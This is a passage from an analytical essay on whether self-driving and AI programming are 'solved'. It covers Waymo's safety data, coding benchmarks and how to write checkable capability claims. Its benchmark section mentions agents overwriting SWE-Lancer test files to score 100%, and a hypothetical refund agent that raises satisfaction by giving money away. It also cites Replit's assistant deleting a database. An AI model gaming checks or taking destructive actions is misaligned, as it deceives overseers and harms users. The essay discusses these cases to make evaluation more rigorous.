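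Musk's best argument is that Tesla has already sold millions of cars, so if its software could drive them unsupervised, an update might put more driverless cars on the road overnight than Waymo could build in decades. But Buteau reports that Dolgov regards driver assistance and full autonomy as "fundamentally two different problems" and doesn't expect one to grow into the other. A car that needs help once in a thousand miles can assist an attentive driver very well, but it can't be left to drive unsupervised.

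### Where Waymo's cars can go

*4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's list of Waymo's 14 service areas as of 1 September 2026. Together they cover about 1,600 square miles, less than 0.05% of US land. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

Within those areas the service is fairly unrestricted. In more than ten cities anyone can download the app and order a car at any hour, according to Waymo. Freeway service is newer and has been less consistent. Waymo suspended it for more than two months in 2026, resumed at the end of July, and in August still hadn't opened Dallas's freeways to riders. There is even less evidence about driving in snow, because the five areas in Waymo's safety statistics get hardly any. Denver, where service began in September, gets plenty, so this winter will be a useful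 test.

Waymo's remote staff advise the cars but don't drive them. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California between July and September 2026, based on filings with the state's regulator. That is about 4 stops for every 100 rides, or one every 200 miles.

In January, Brooks wrote that people believed the cars got remote help every few miles. The filings suggest that the actual rate is much lower, unless remote staff settle most requests while the car is still moving, which wouldn't count as stops. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so Waymo needed more help in total as its cars drove further. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 to go out to the cars for small jobs, such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

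Brooks describes an encounter that shows why remote help exists. An empty Waymo came down his steep street in San Francisco towards a delivery truck with a nine-foot load sticking out of the back. It tried three times to squeeze past, and each time Brooks made it back off by walking towards it. It then turned round and left, presumably on a remote worker's instructions. Brooks says a human driver would have seen at once that the truck wasn't going to move out of the way downhill.

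### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut across much of San Francisco turned off the traffic lights. Drivers there are supposed to treat a junction with dark lights as an all-way stop. Many Waymos stopped at these junctions and stayed there, blocking traffic.

Waymo said, in a statement Brooks quotes, that its cars are designed to follow the rule but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and instructed the cars to park. It said it had introduced the checks out of caution when the service was small. It would now give the cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively, it said.

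This looks to Brooks like a debugging feature that Waymo should have made unnecessary before expanding, with too few people staffing it. He is uneasy that the remedy is to remove a safety check. He also worries that the next big earthquake could bring down the mobile network and leave the human helpers dealing with their own emergencies.

The two accounts agree on the main point, that the service depended on people in a way that wasn't apparent on ordinary days. One remote stop every 200 miles is easy to staff if the stops are spread out. California's filings imply about 1,760 such stops a day across the state in the summer of 2026. If a quarter of the 7,000 crossings in the power cut had led to a request, San Francisco alone would have produced about that many within hours. The average rate of human help is therefore a poor guide to the worst day, when many cars have the same problem at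 once.

Such a failure can matter even when nobody is hurt, and blocked junctions hardly affect crash statistics. A city that relied on driverless taxis would have to count blocked junctions, delayed fire engines and stranded passengers separately.

### How Waymo compares its crashes with people's

Waymo's newest comparison covers 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, up to June 2026. It calculates the rate per mile of crashes that Waymo must report to the federal road safety regulator, regardless of who was at fault.

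The human baseline comes from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo's researchers give more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, since busy streets have more crashes. They also assume that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and raise the human figure for those crashes to match.

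| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo, or in the human driver's own vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The top row is based on very few events. Waymo had about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 predicted by the baseline. Because of chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, but even 85% would be a large improvement.

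Waymo's advantage is largest at junctions, where it had 15 injury crashes and the baseline predicts 404. It is smallest in rear-end collisions, with 88 against a predicted 169. Most of those are probably other drivers hitting the Waymo, which has a limited ability to prevent such crashes.

In a post about these results, Waymo wrote that at least 841 people had "avoided injuries". That number is an estimate, the difference between the about 1,024 injury crashes that the baseline predicts and the about 183 that happened. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the difference falls to about 510 and the reduction falls from 82% to 74%. Such choices affect the size of the estimated benefit but not its direction.

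### What outsiders found

The main independent check is *Rise of the machines*, a study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), two of whom are at IIHS. The three researchers read the company reports on 736 crashes of self-driving vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

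The results varied a lot between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on very few miles.

The choice of baseline also matters a lot in San Francisco. Waymo assumes that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. Without its correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's figure would still be about 4.6. Most of the remaining difference is probably geographic, because Waymo weights its baseline towards the busy streets it serves, while the IIHS study averages over the wider urban area. Waymo's approach seems fairer if its weighting is right, but the company's own researchers developed it. Even with the lower baseline and a stricter count of Waymo's crashes, Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer injury crashes.

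Some of the benefit comes from empty cars, which have no passengers to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined reports from all operators and found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66% of the human-driven ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell as much as injury crashes did, which is good evidence that empty seats don't explain the whole result.

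Waymo's crash rate per mile also includes miles driven empty, a problem that airbag data don't solve. In the summer of 2026, Waymo's cars were empty for almost half their miles in California. A four-mile trip to a restaurant adds about four miles of traffic when a person drives, but may add eight in a Waymo. If the share of empty miles were the same everywhere, Waymo would have about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, about two thirds below the human rate instead of 82% below.

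The crash reports are also in doubt because the operators write them. Jang had an AI model read them and decide which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, but the model got only 7 of these right, apparently because it followed the company's wording. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but they can't keep reading every report as the fleets grow. IIHS concludes that the cars are safer "on a limited scale" and that the federal data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

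Finally, the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Beating it shows that replacing typical drivers with Waymos would reduce crashes, but not that a Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car.

### Whether the miles are enough to judge deaths

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. Its total is close to the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that figure assumes no deaths.

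As a rough comparison, human drivers in the IIHS study's four cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo's category for serious injuries and deaths contains only about three crashes, so it can't have been in many more than three fatal ones. Over the same distance, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time, and one or none under 2% of the time.

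The evidence therefore leans in Waymo's favour but is not conclusive. By RAND's formula, a fleet with half the human rate of fatal crashes would need to drive about 560 million miles to have a good chance of proving that it was safer. Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles in its latest quarter, so it could reach that total in about a year and a half.

### How much of the driving Waymo does

Hubbard reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its highest monthly total in the state and 50% more than a year earlier. Waymo's national fleet had at least 3,800 cars, about 1,200 of them around San Francisco. Dolgov said in his talk that the national total was half a million trips a week.

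Waymo's operation is large for a taxi company but accounts for a tiny share of American driving. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo accounts for about one mile in 16,000, or closer to one in 30,000 if miles without passengers are excluded. Driverless taxis in China also make up a minute share of traffic there.

Brooks expects the rest to be slow. He describes four time scales. Hype can spread almost at once, research takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid demonstration, mass adoption takes 20 years for software and longer for hardware, and a technology needs over 50 years of use at scale to reshape the economy. He warns that people see progress on one scale and expect it on another. Self-driving cars fit his pattern well so far. It took 20 years to get from Dickmanns's car to the Urban Challenge and another 13 to get to a public service.

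A reader replied under the essay that these cycles are getting shorter and that ten years might now be enough. Brooks answered that people had made the same "this time is different" mistake in all of his examples. Waymo's mileage is some evidence for the reader's view, however. Its first 100 million driverless miles took over 16 years from the start of the project, and the next 100 million took about six months. The total rose from 127 million miles in September 2025 (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025) to over 220 million by the following March (Waymo, 2026).

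In 2018 Brooks predicted that no American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of stops before 2032. He has since granted that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like one, eight years early, but he objects that it relies on remote staff. In January 2026 he expected Waymo to go from five cities to ten during the year, and it had reached 14 areas by September.

Growth from almost nothing looks fast, though, and the latest figures are more modest. Waymo's rides in California fell by 3% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while its miles rose by 18%, most of them without passengers. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo may have been using cars to prepare for new areas.

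Waymo would have to drive 160 times as far as it does now to do 1% of American driving. That would take a little over seven years if its mileage doubled every year, and about 600,000 taxis at today's mileage per car. Someone has to build, charge, clean and repair each taxi, which is why Brooks thinks hardware spreads slowly. Services can also shut down. General Motors closed its driverless taxi company, Cruise, in 2024, a year after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had just been hit by another vehicle.

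### A verdict for each level

Waymo's project had demonstrated by 2015 that a car could complete a ride without a human driver. But nobody has demonstrated that a car can drive itself anywhere a competent person can. A single car that handled unmapped country roads, ice and city traffic would be early evidence of this.

**Driving is solved under constraints for Waymo, on mapped city streets without snow and with remote staff on call.** Its cars injure people much less often than human drivers do there, and independent researchers agree. The claim can't include freeways or snow until each has its own crash rates. A run of fatal crashes, a software update that raised the injury rate, or more days like the power cut would weaken the verdict. Tesla could earn the same verdict by publishing its unsupervised miles and crashes and letting outsiders check them.

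Driving is not yet **deployed at scale**, because one mile in 16,000 is a small share of driving, however good the cars are. A narrower claim about taxi rides in central San Francisco would pass, since Waymo is already an ordinary way to get around there. For driving as a whole, self-driving cars would have to cover at least one percent of national mileage, including in places with bad winters. Musk's "essentially solved" isn't limited to particular places or kinds of trips, so he has to defend the broad claim.

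## Is programming solved?

Boris Cherny makes a narrower claim than Elon Musk, that coding is solved for the kinds of coding he does. In a May 2026 interview with Platformer, he complained that people quote him without that limit. LeadDev's *Claude Code creator says developers will become builders. Do they agree?* (2026) includes both versions, with an unqualified "coding is solved" in the summary and the limited claim further down.

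### What Cherny claims

Cherny works on Claude Code's command-line program, which is fairly new, and on desktop and mobile apps that he calls small and simple. He says coding isn't solved for customers such as NASA, because the model still makes mistakes in their large, complicated codebases. So by his own account, it's false that coding is solved for all software, but he says it is getting solved for a growing share of the code people write.

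Cherny's main evidence is his own work. In January 2026 he wrote on X that Claude had written all his code for over two months. He had shipped 27 pull requests one day and 22 the next, according to Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which someone normally reviews before merging it into the main version. By June he said it had been about eight months since he last wrote code by hand. At a Fortune conference, he said he had been managing a few hundred agents that morning and that on some days he manages tens of thousands, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*.

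Cherny's figures for the company are less certain. In January he said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, but a spokesperson told Nolan it was 70% to 90%, and about 90% for Claude Code. In May, Cherny said Claude had written all of Claude Code for over six months, a period that includes January. The difference between 90% and 100% is small, but it matters if people were still writing the hardest tenth of the code.

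All these figures are shares of the finished code, not success rates. If Claude needed five attempts for every change that Cherny accepted, it would still have written 100% of his code.

Cherny also has a commercial interest, since he runs the product. He encourages firms to compare its price with an engineer's pay instead of with a $20-a-month coding assistant. In early November, Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that month, in what could be the largest such sale ever, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. On the other hand, Cherny mentioned that the product makes mistakes on NASA's code, which he didn't need to do to sell it.

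### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

For two years the standard test of AI programming was SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues at Princeton released in 2023. They collected problems users had reported in open-source projects, along with the fixes programmers wrote. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved under 2% of them. In 2024 OpenAI had programmers check the problems and published 500 of the sounder ones as SWE-bench Verified.

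An agent gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the human fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). Epoch AI explains that a program then runs two groups of tests. Tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it check whether the patch solves the problem. Tests that passed both before and after check whether the patch has broken something else.

By METR's account, the best models solved 40% to 52% of the benchmark's problems in early 2025 and 70% to 75% by August. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmark was then close to saturated, because Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are flawed, so an agent that solved every sound problem might score only 90% to 95%.

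The answers were also public, because the projects' own records include the fixes. In February 2026 OpenAI, which created the Verified set, argued that the set no longer measured progress at the frontier. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) cites contamination (models having seen the answers in training) and problems with the tests as the reasons.

Even with some contamination, agents have clearly repaired real bugs in real software, so AI programming is demonstrated. More recent demonstrations are much larger. Cherny's favourite involves Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to rewrite it in a different programming language in six days, a job that Cherny estimates would have taken a team about a year. Lichtenberg adds that Sumner knows Bun better than anyone and was therefore the best possible supervisor for the agents.

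### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests check only what their writers thought of. If a programmer tests invoice software only on bills in euros and dollars, the software can pass every test and still get yen wrong. Passing tests is also weak evidence that the code will be easy to change. An agent might copy a calculation into five places instead of writing it once. The program would work, but whoever later corrects the calculation could miss a copy.

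METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with the judgement of a person reading the code. METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the automatic tests, which it hadn't seen in advance, in 38% of its attempts. This figure excludes some runs in which it had found the human fix online.

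METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's pull requests and judged that none was good enough to merge as it stood, including the four that had passed all the tests. All four had too few tests of their own, three lacked proper documentation, three had formatting errors or similar faults, and one didn't do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of the four, about a third of the time the original work took.

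Four pull requests is a very small sample. Even if half of all test-passing pull requests were good enough to merge, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the four would be. The two projects also have unusually high standards, and METR's staff don't maintain either of them.

A second study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, corrected most of these weaknesses. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes are accepted, from three of the twelve open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests.

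The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68%. METR treated that as the maximum achievable rate, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores on average. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

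Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. Others were for patches that broke other code or, despite passing the tests, didn't fix the reported problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on the older Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would read the maintainer's comments and try again. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The human versions of the patches also changed only about 17 lines on average, so the results may not apply to larger jobs.

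The newest model in the study is now over a year old. In roughly the same period, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, so maintainers would probably accept much more of the work of today's agents. The study still shows that a benchmark score can be far higher than an acceptance rate.

### How much of the world's code AI writes

Outside the AI companies, published figures for the share of code written by AI are lower and mostly older. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of its code, and Salesforce gave a similar figure. Nolan reports that a study in *Science* in January 2026 put the share at about 29% for Python functions by American programmers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. When Cherny asked a couple of hundred people from the start-up programme Y Combinator whether AI wrote all their code, about half raised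 their hands. Their companies are new and have a few employees each, so their code is more like Cherny's than NASA's.

Nearly all programmers now use AI to some extent. DX, which sells tools for measuring programmers' work, reports that adoption has been above 90% across the industry since the start of 2026.

More code doesn't necessarily mean more software. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, according to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher. Anthropic said this figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines regardless of quality. Kwa calculates that if the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

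Lines of code can grow much faster than finished software. In a study of over 100,000 GitHub developers, researchers from MIT and the Wharton School found that agents working alongside a programmer increased lines of code by 741%, or slightly more than eightfold, about the same growth as Anthropic's. But pull requests rose by 65% and software releases by only 20%, according to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*. The researchers attribute the gap to the human work that comes after the code is written, such as reviewing and testing. The 20% may understate the benefit, because a release can contain more than it used to.

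### Whether AI makes programmers faster

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had made them 19% slower. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the trial's summary.

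This result covers people who knew their code very well and used tools from early 2025, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, though it is still cited as evidence about AI programming in general. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

| Trial | Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
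| From August 2025, people from the first trial | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new recruits | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the newer figures unreliable, and probably too low. Many programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and the pay had dropped from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

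Leaving out a few such tasks can hide the whole benefit. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 2 hours with it and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. If the programmer withholds the tenth task, the trial will find no benefit.

In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times (METR, 2026). Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a nice-to-have dashboard. METR's own employees, who knew how badly the programmers in the first trial had misjudged AI's effect on their speed, reported the smallest gains.

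The newest experiment avoids the problem of withheld tasks by giving everyone the same one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. The experiment doesn't show how either group would have done without AI, but a 1.8-fold difference between two models released in the same year makes it hard to believe that the slowdown of early 2025 still applies.

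People's estimates of their own productivity gains remain much higher than other measures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's investigation of the company found its models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Both figures could be right, because computing power and other factors also limit how fast models improve. Outsiders can't tell whether they are, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on.

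### Bugs and upkeep

If AI lets a firm produce eight times as much code with half as many bugs per line, the firm will have four times as many bugs. A speed trial that ends when the programmer finishes the task doesn't measure this increase. In Google's 2025 DORA survey of software teams, those that used more AI delivered software faster but had less stable releases. That is only a correlation, and the tools have improved since.

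At the Fortune conference, Lichtenberg reports, Cherny said that code review became the bottleneck once Claude removed the one in writing code. Anthropic now relies on a team of Claude agents to review each pull request before a person approves it. At 27 pull requests in a ten-hour day, one engineer would have 22 minutes for each and no time for anything else, so the person's approval probably can't be very thorough. Cherny says the agents catch "pretty much every bug", but he doesn't say how many they miss. Maintainability and security became the next bottlenecks, and Anthropic has assigned agents to those too.

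### What counts as programming

Many programmers object that writing code was never the hard part. Drew DeVault, a software engineer, told LeadDev that engineering means careful planning and understanding how a solution fits the rest of a system. Katie Wokasch, who leads product engineering at name.com, is friendlier to AI but says experienced engineers still have to decide what is fit to release.

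Cherny told Platformer that this criticism is "totally right". He said that typing code used to take up perhaps half his day, and that he spent the rest talking to users, coming up with ideas, planning and debugging. He says engineers now have more time for such work. He therefore doesn't count debugging as coding, though most programmers would consider it a central part of programming.

The size of that other part limits how much faster coding can help. If writing code takes up a share *f* of the work, and AI makes it *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

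1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

times faster. With *f* at one half, even instant code would only double an engineer's speed. Dubach (2026) puts the share at 25% to 35% of the work of making and maintaining software, which would limit the gain to between 1.3 and 1.5 times. Larger gains require AI to help with the rest of the job.

AI has begun to suggest what to build. Cherny says that deciding this is what remains for people, but he also says that on many mornings Claude has already prepared changes that it thought of itself after reading users' complaints. Progress is uneven, however. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of the company's research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. Even so, the median OpenAI researcher surveyed would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents for three months.

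Cherny and Wokasch mostly disagree about words. Both think that AI can write a great deal of code and that people must still judge it. Cherny calls the writing "coding" and says it is solved, while Wokasch cares more about the judging. DeVault disagrees with them about the facts, since he calls the tools' results "garbage". Whether he is right depends on how often AI's changes work, how often someone has to redo them, and how they hold up after a year, particularly in large, old codebases.

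### The strongest claim the evidence supports

**AI agents can write nearly all the code for new and fairly small software products, if engineers who know the product direct them and approve the changes.** Anthropic has done this with Claude Code, and many start-ups say they do it too. This is more than a one-off demonstration, but it doesn't yet count as solved under constraints, because nobody has published a success rate. Cherny could provide one by reporting what share of the agents' changes his team rejects, rewrites or later reverses.

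AI assistance with programming is deployed at scale, since nearly every programmer uses it, but outsiders don't know how often its code fails. Waymo, by contrast, has a measured injury rate but drives only about one mile in 16,000. AI that programs by itself is not yet deployed at scale, and incidents such as Replit's assistant deleting a database are a reason to keep people in charge of it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a bolder prediction at Davos in January 2026, when he said AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. The twelve months end next month. OpenAI's agents still fail most tasks that take a person half a day or more, so his prediction will probably turn out to be too early, though by less than Musk's was.

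## How should a capability claim be written so that others can check it?

An author who wants others to be able to check a claim has to define its terms and say who will judge it before anyone knows the result. Amodei didn't say how much of software engineering counts as "most" of it, or who would decide, so people will probably disagree about whether he was right when the twelve months in his prediction run out in January. The eight parts listed for the invoice software are enough to understand a result, but someone who wants to repeat or refute it needs eleven.

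| Part | What to write | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model version, harness, tools and settings | Nobody can tell whether a different result comes from a different system |
| Tasks | Everything the claim covers, and how testers draw a random sample from it | The developer can pick easy cases |
| Conditions | Languages, places, amounts and exclusions | The developer can declare a failure out of scope afterwards |
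| Human help | What people may do, and how often they did it | The score measures people and software together |
| Cost and time | A limit per task, including failed attempts | A result that few can afford looks like one that anyone can use |
| Criterion and judge | A written rule, and someone independent to apply it | The developer marks its own work |
| Threshold | A minimum success rate, with a confidence interval | A lucky run passes |
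| Number of runs | How many tasks, and how many attempts at each, fixed beforehand | The developer can stop while it is ahead |
| All attempts | Every run, including crashes and abandoned ones | Readers see successes without a denominator |
| Dates | When the test took place, and when the claim lapses | People quote an old rate for an updated system |
| Refutation | The result that would make the author withdraw the claim | The author can explain any failure away |

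The last row is the best place to start, because if an author can't describe a result that would change their mind, the rest of the claim is probably too vague to test.

### One claim about refunds, written three ways

Suppose a company sells software that decides refund requests for online shops, and it announces that AI has solved customer refunds. If it means that the capability has been demonstrated, it could write:

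> On 2 November 2026, refund agent 3.2 completed one refund without human help. It read a customer's complaint about a broken lamp, found the order, checked the shop's policy and returned $40 to the customer's card. The run took three minutes and cost 30 cents. This was the agent's seventh attempt at the request, and recordings of all seven are public. The claim is false if anyone helped during the run or if the policy didn't allow the refund.

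The threshold is one success and the sample size is one, so the company should state the number of attempts to keep readers from mistaking the result for a success rate. It should also choose a request that the shop ought to grant, because an agent that does nothing can pass a test where the request should be refused, as happened on τ-bench.

A claim about one shop, under constraints, takes more work:

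> Refund agent 3.2 decides at least 98% of refund requests correctly at one online shop. The claim covers requests made in English within 30 days of delivery, for orders under $200. The agent may pass up to 10% of these requests to staff, and nobody may correct its other decisions before they take effect. Each decision costs under 50 cents and takes under five minutes. Testers will draw 1,000 of the agent's decisions at random from March 2027, at most one per customer. They will then keep drawing until they have 300 requests that the shop should have refused. Two members of staff will decide each request from the written policy before they see the agent's decision, and a third will settle disagreements. The agent passes if it gets at most 12 of the 1,000 wrong and at most 8 of the 300. The shop will publish every result. The company will withdraw the claim if the agent gets 29 or more of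 the 1,000 wrong, and the claim lapses when the agent or the policy changes.

An agent with a true success rate of exactly 98% would make 12 or fewer errors in 1,000 decisions less than 4% of the time, so a pass is good evidence that the real rate is higher. Twenty-nine or more errors would be about as unlikely, so they would count as a refutation. Anything from 13 to 28 errors leaves the question open. The company should expect this fairly often, since even an agent that is right 99% of the time would make more than 12 errors in about 21% of tests.

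Refusals need a separate limit because most requests are legitimate. If the shop should refuse one request in five, an agent that pays everybody is right 80% of the time. An agent could also make all 12 of its permitted errors by paying people it should have refused, or 6% of the roughly 200 such people in the sample. Allowing at most 8 errors in 300 requests that should be refused establishes that the agent handles at least 95% of such requests correctly.

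The criterion is the shop's policy rather than customer satisfaction, because a refund agent could please customers by giving away money, like the AI Socher imagines that raises satisfaction scores by giving customers $10,000 for each failed order. Staff decide first because they might otherwise just go along with the agent, which was a weakness of the acne pilot in Utah. The shop should also report how often its two reviewers disagreed. If they disagreed about 5% of requests, the policy is too vague for a 98% threshold to mean much.

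With one refusal in five, the testers will need about 1,500 requests. If two people each spend three minutes on every request, the check takes 150 person-hours. A company that hopes to sell the agent to thousands of shops can afford to pay for that work, but the amount of work explains why so many companies publish a video instead.

The claim that AI refunds are deployed at scale concerns a whole industry:

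> Between July and December 2028, AI agents from any developer will decide at least half of all refund requests to online shops in the United States with no human review, and at least 98% of those decisions will be correct. The claim covers all languages, products and prices. An outside auditor will draw 400 shops at random, with each shop's chance of selection proportional to the number of requests it receives, then draw 25 requests at random from each. The auditor will judge the decisions by each shop's own policy and publish the results by shop, language and type of request, along with the cost per decision. The claim holds if the lower 95% confidence limit for each figure is above that figure's threshold. It is false if the upper limit for either figure is below its threshold.

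If every shop uses AI for all its requests or for none, 10,000 requests from 400 shops amount to only 400 independent observations of AI use, and the measured share would have to reach about 54% to establish that the true share is at least half. Errors may also cluster by shop, because a badly set up agent may get all 25 of a shop's decisions wrong. The auditor therefore has to calculate the margin of error from the differences between shops.

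The company can't supply this evidence alone because most of the records belong to shops that use other products or none. A trade body or a regulator could collect them. Until one does, the company can truthfully say how many shops have bought its agent, but not that AI has solved refunds across the industry.

### Checklists and reporting standards

A well-written claim can still rest on a faulty test. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for finding such faults. The first part covers task validity, meaning that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The second covers outcome validity, meaning that the scoring gives a pass if and only if the agent completed the task. The third covers reporting, including releasing the data and scoring code, measuring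 statistical significance and comparing the results with baselines.

Applying the checklist to the refund test would reveal several ways the result could be misleading. If the agent can open records that contain the reviewers' decisions, it can copy them. If an earlier run left an order marked as refunded, the next run starts from false data. A scorer that checks only the order in question will miss that the agent also cancelled a different one. A scorer that only searches the agent's reply for the right phrase will pass an agent that pastes in the whole refund policy.

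Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their scoring, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The flaws could make scores too high or too low. On SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any of the work. On OSWorld, which tests computer use, 13 of the 46 tasks in the web browser section had stopped working because the websites had changed. This lowered one leading agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points.

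*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) complements the checklist for test builders with a standard for people who report results, made up of 28 criteria in six groups. The standard is meant for tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but most of the criteria would apply equally well to tests on refunds. A report should give the exact model version, the number of test items and runs, the uncertainty, an example item and the level of agreement between human graders. It should also include people's results on the same test, or a reason why no such comparison makes sense, and state what result would have falsified its conclusion.

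These details matter because developers change tests. For example, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice biology benchmark into open-ended questions for its report on o3. That made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who didn't know about the change might compare the new scores with scores from the original version.

When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. A shop could do the same with its fraud-detection rules. However, the standard covers only the reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion by describing a badly designed test in full detail.

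The American standards agency, NIST, published draft guidance on automated benchmarks in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the draft covers choosing a benchmark that fits the evaluation's purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST says benchmarks can't meet every need. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by some of the researchers behind the Princeton reliability study, argues that accuracy alone is not enough.

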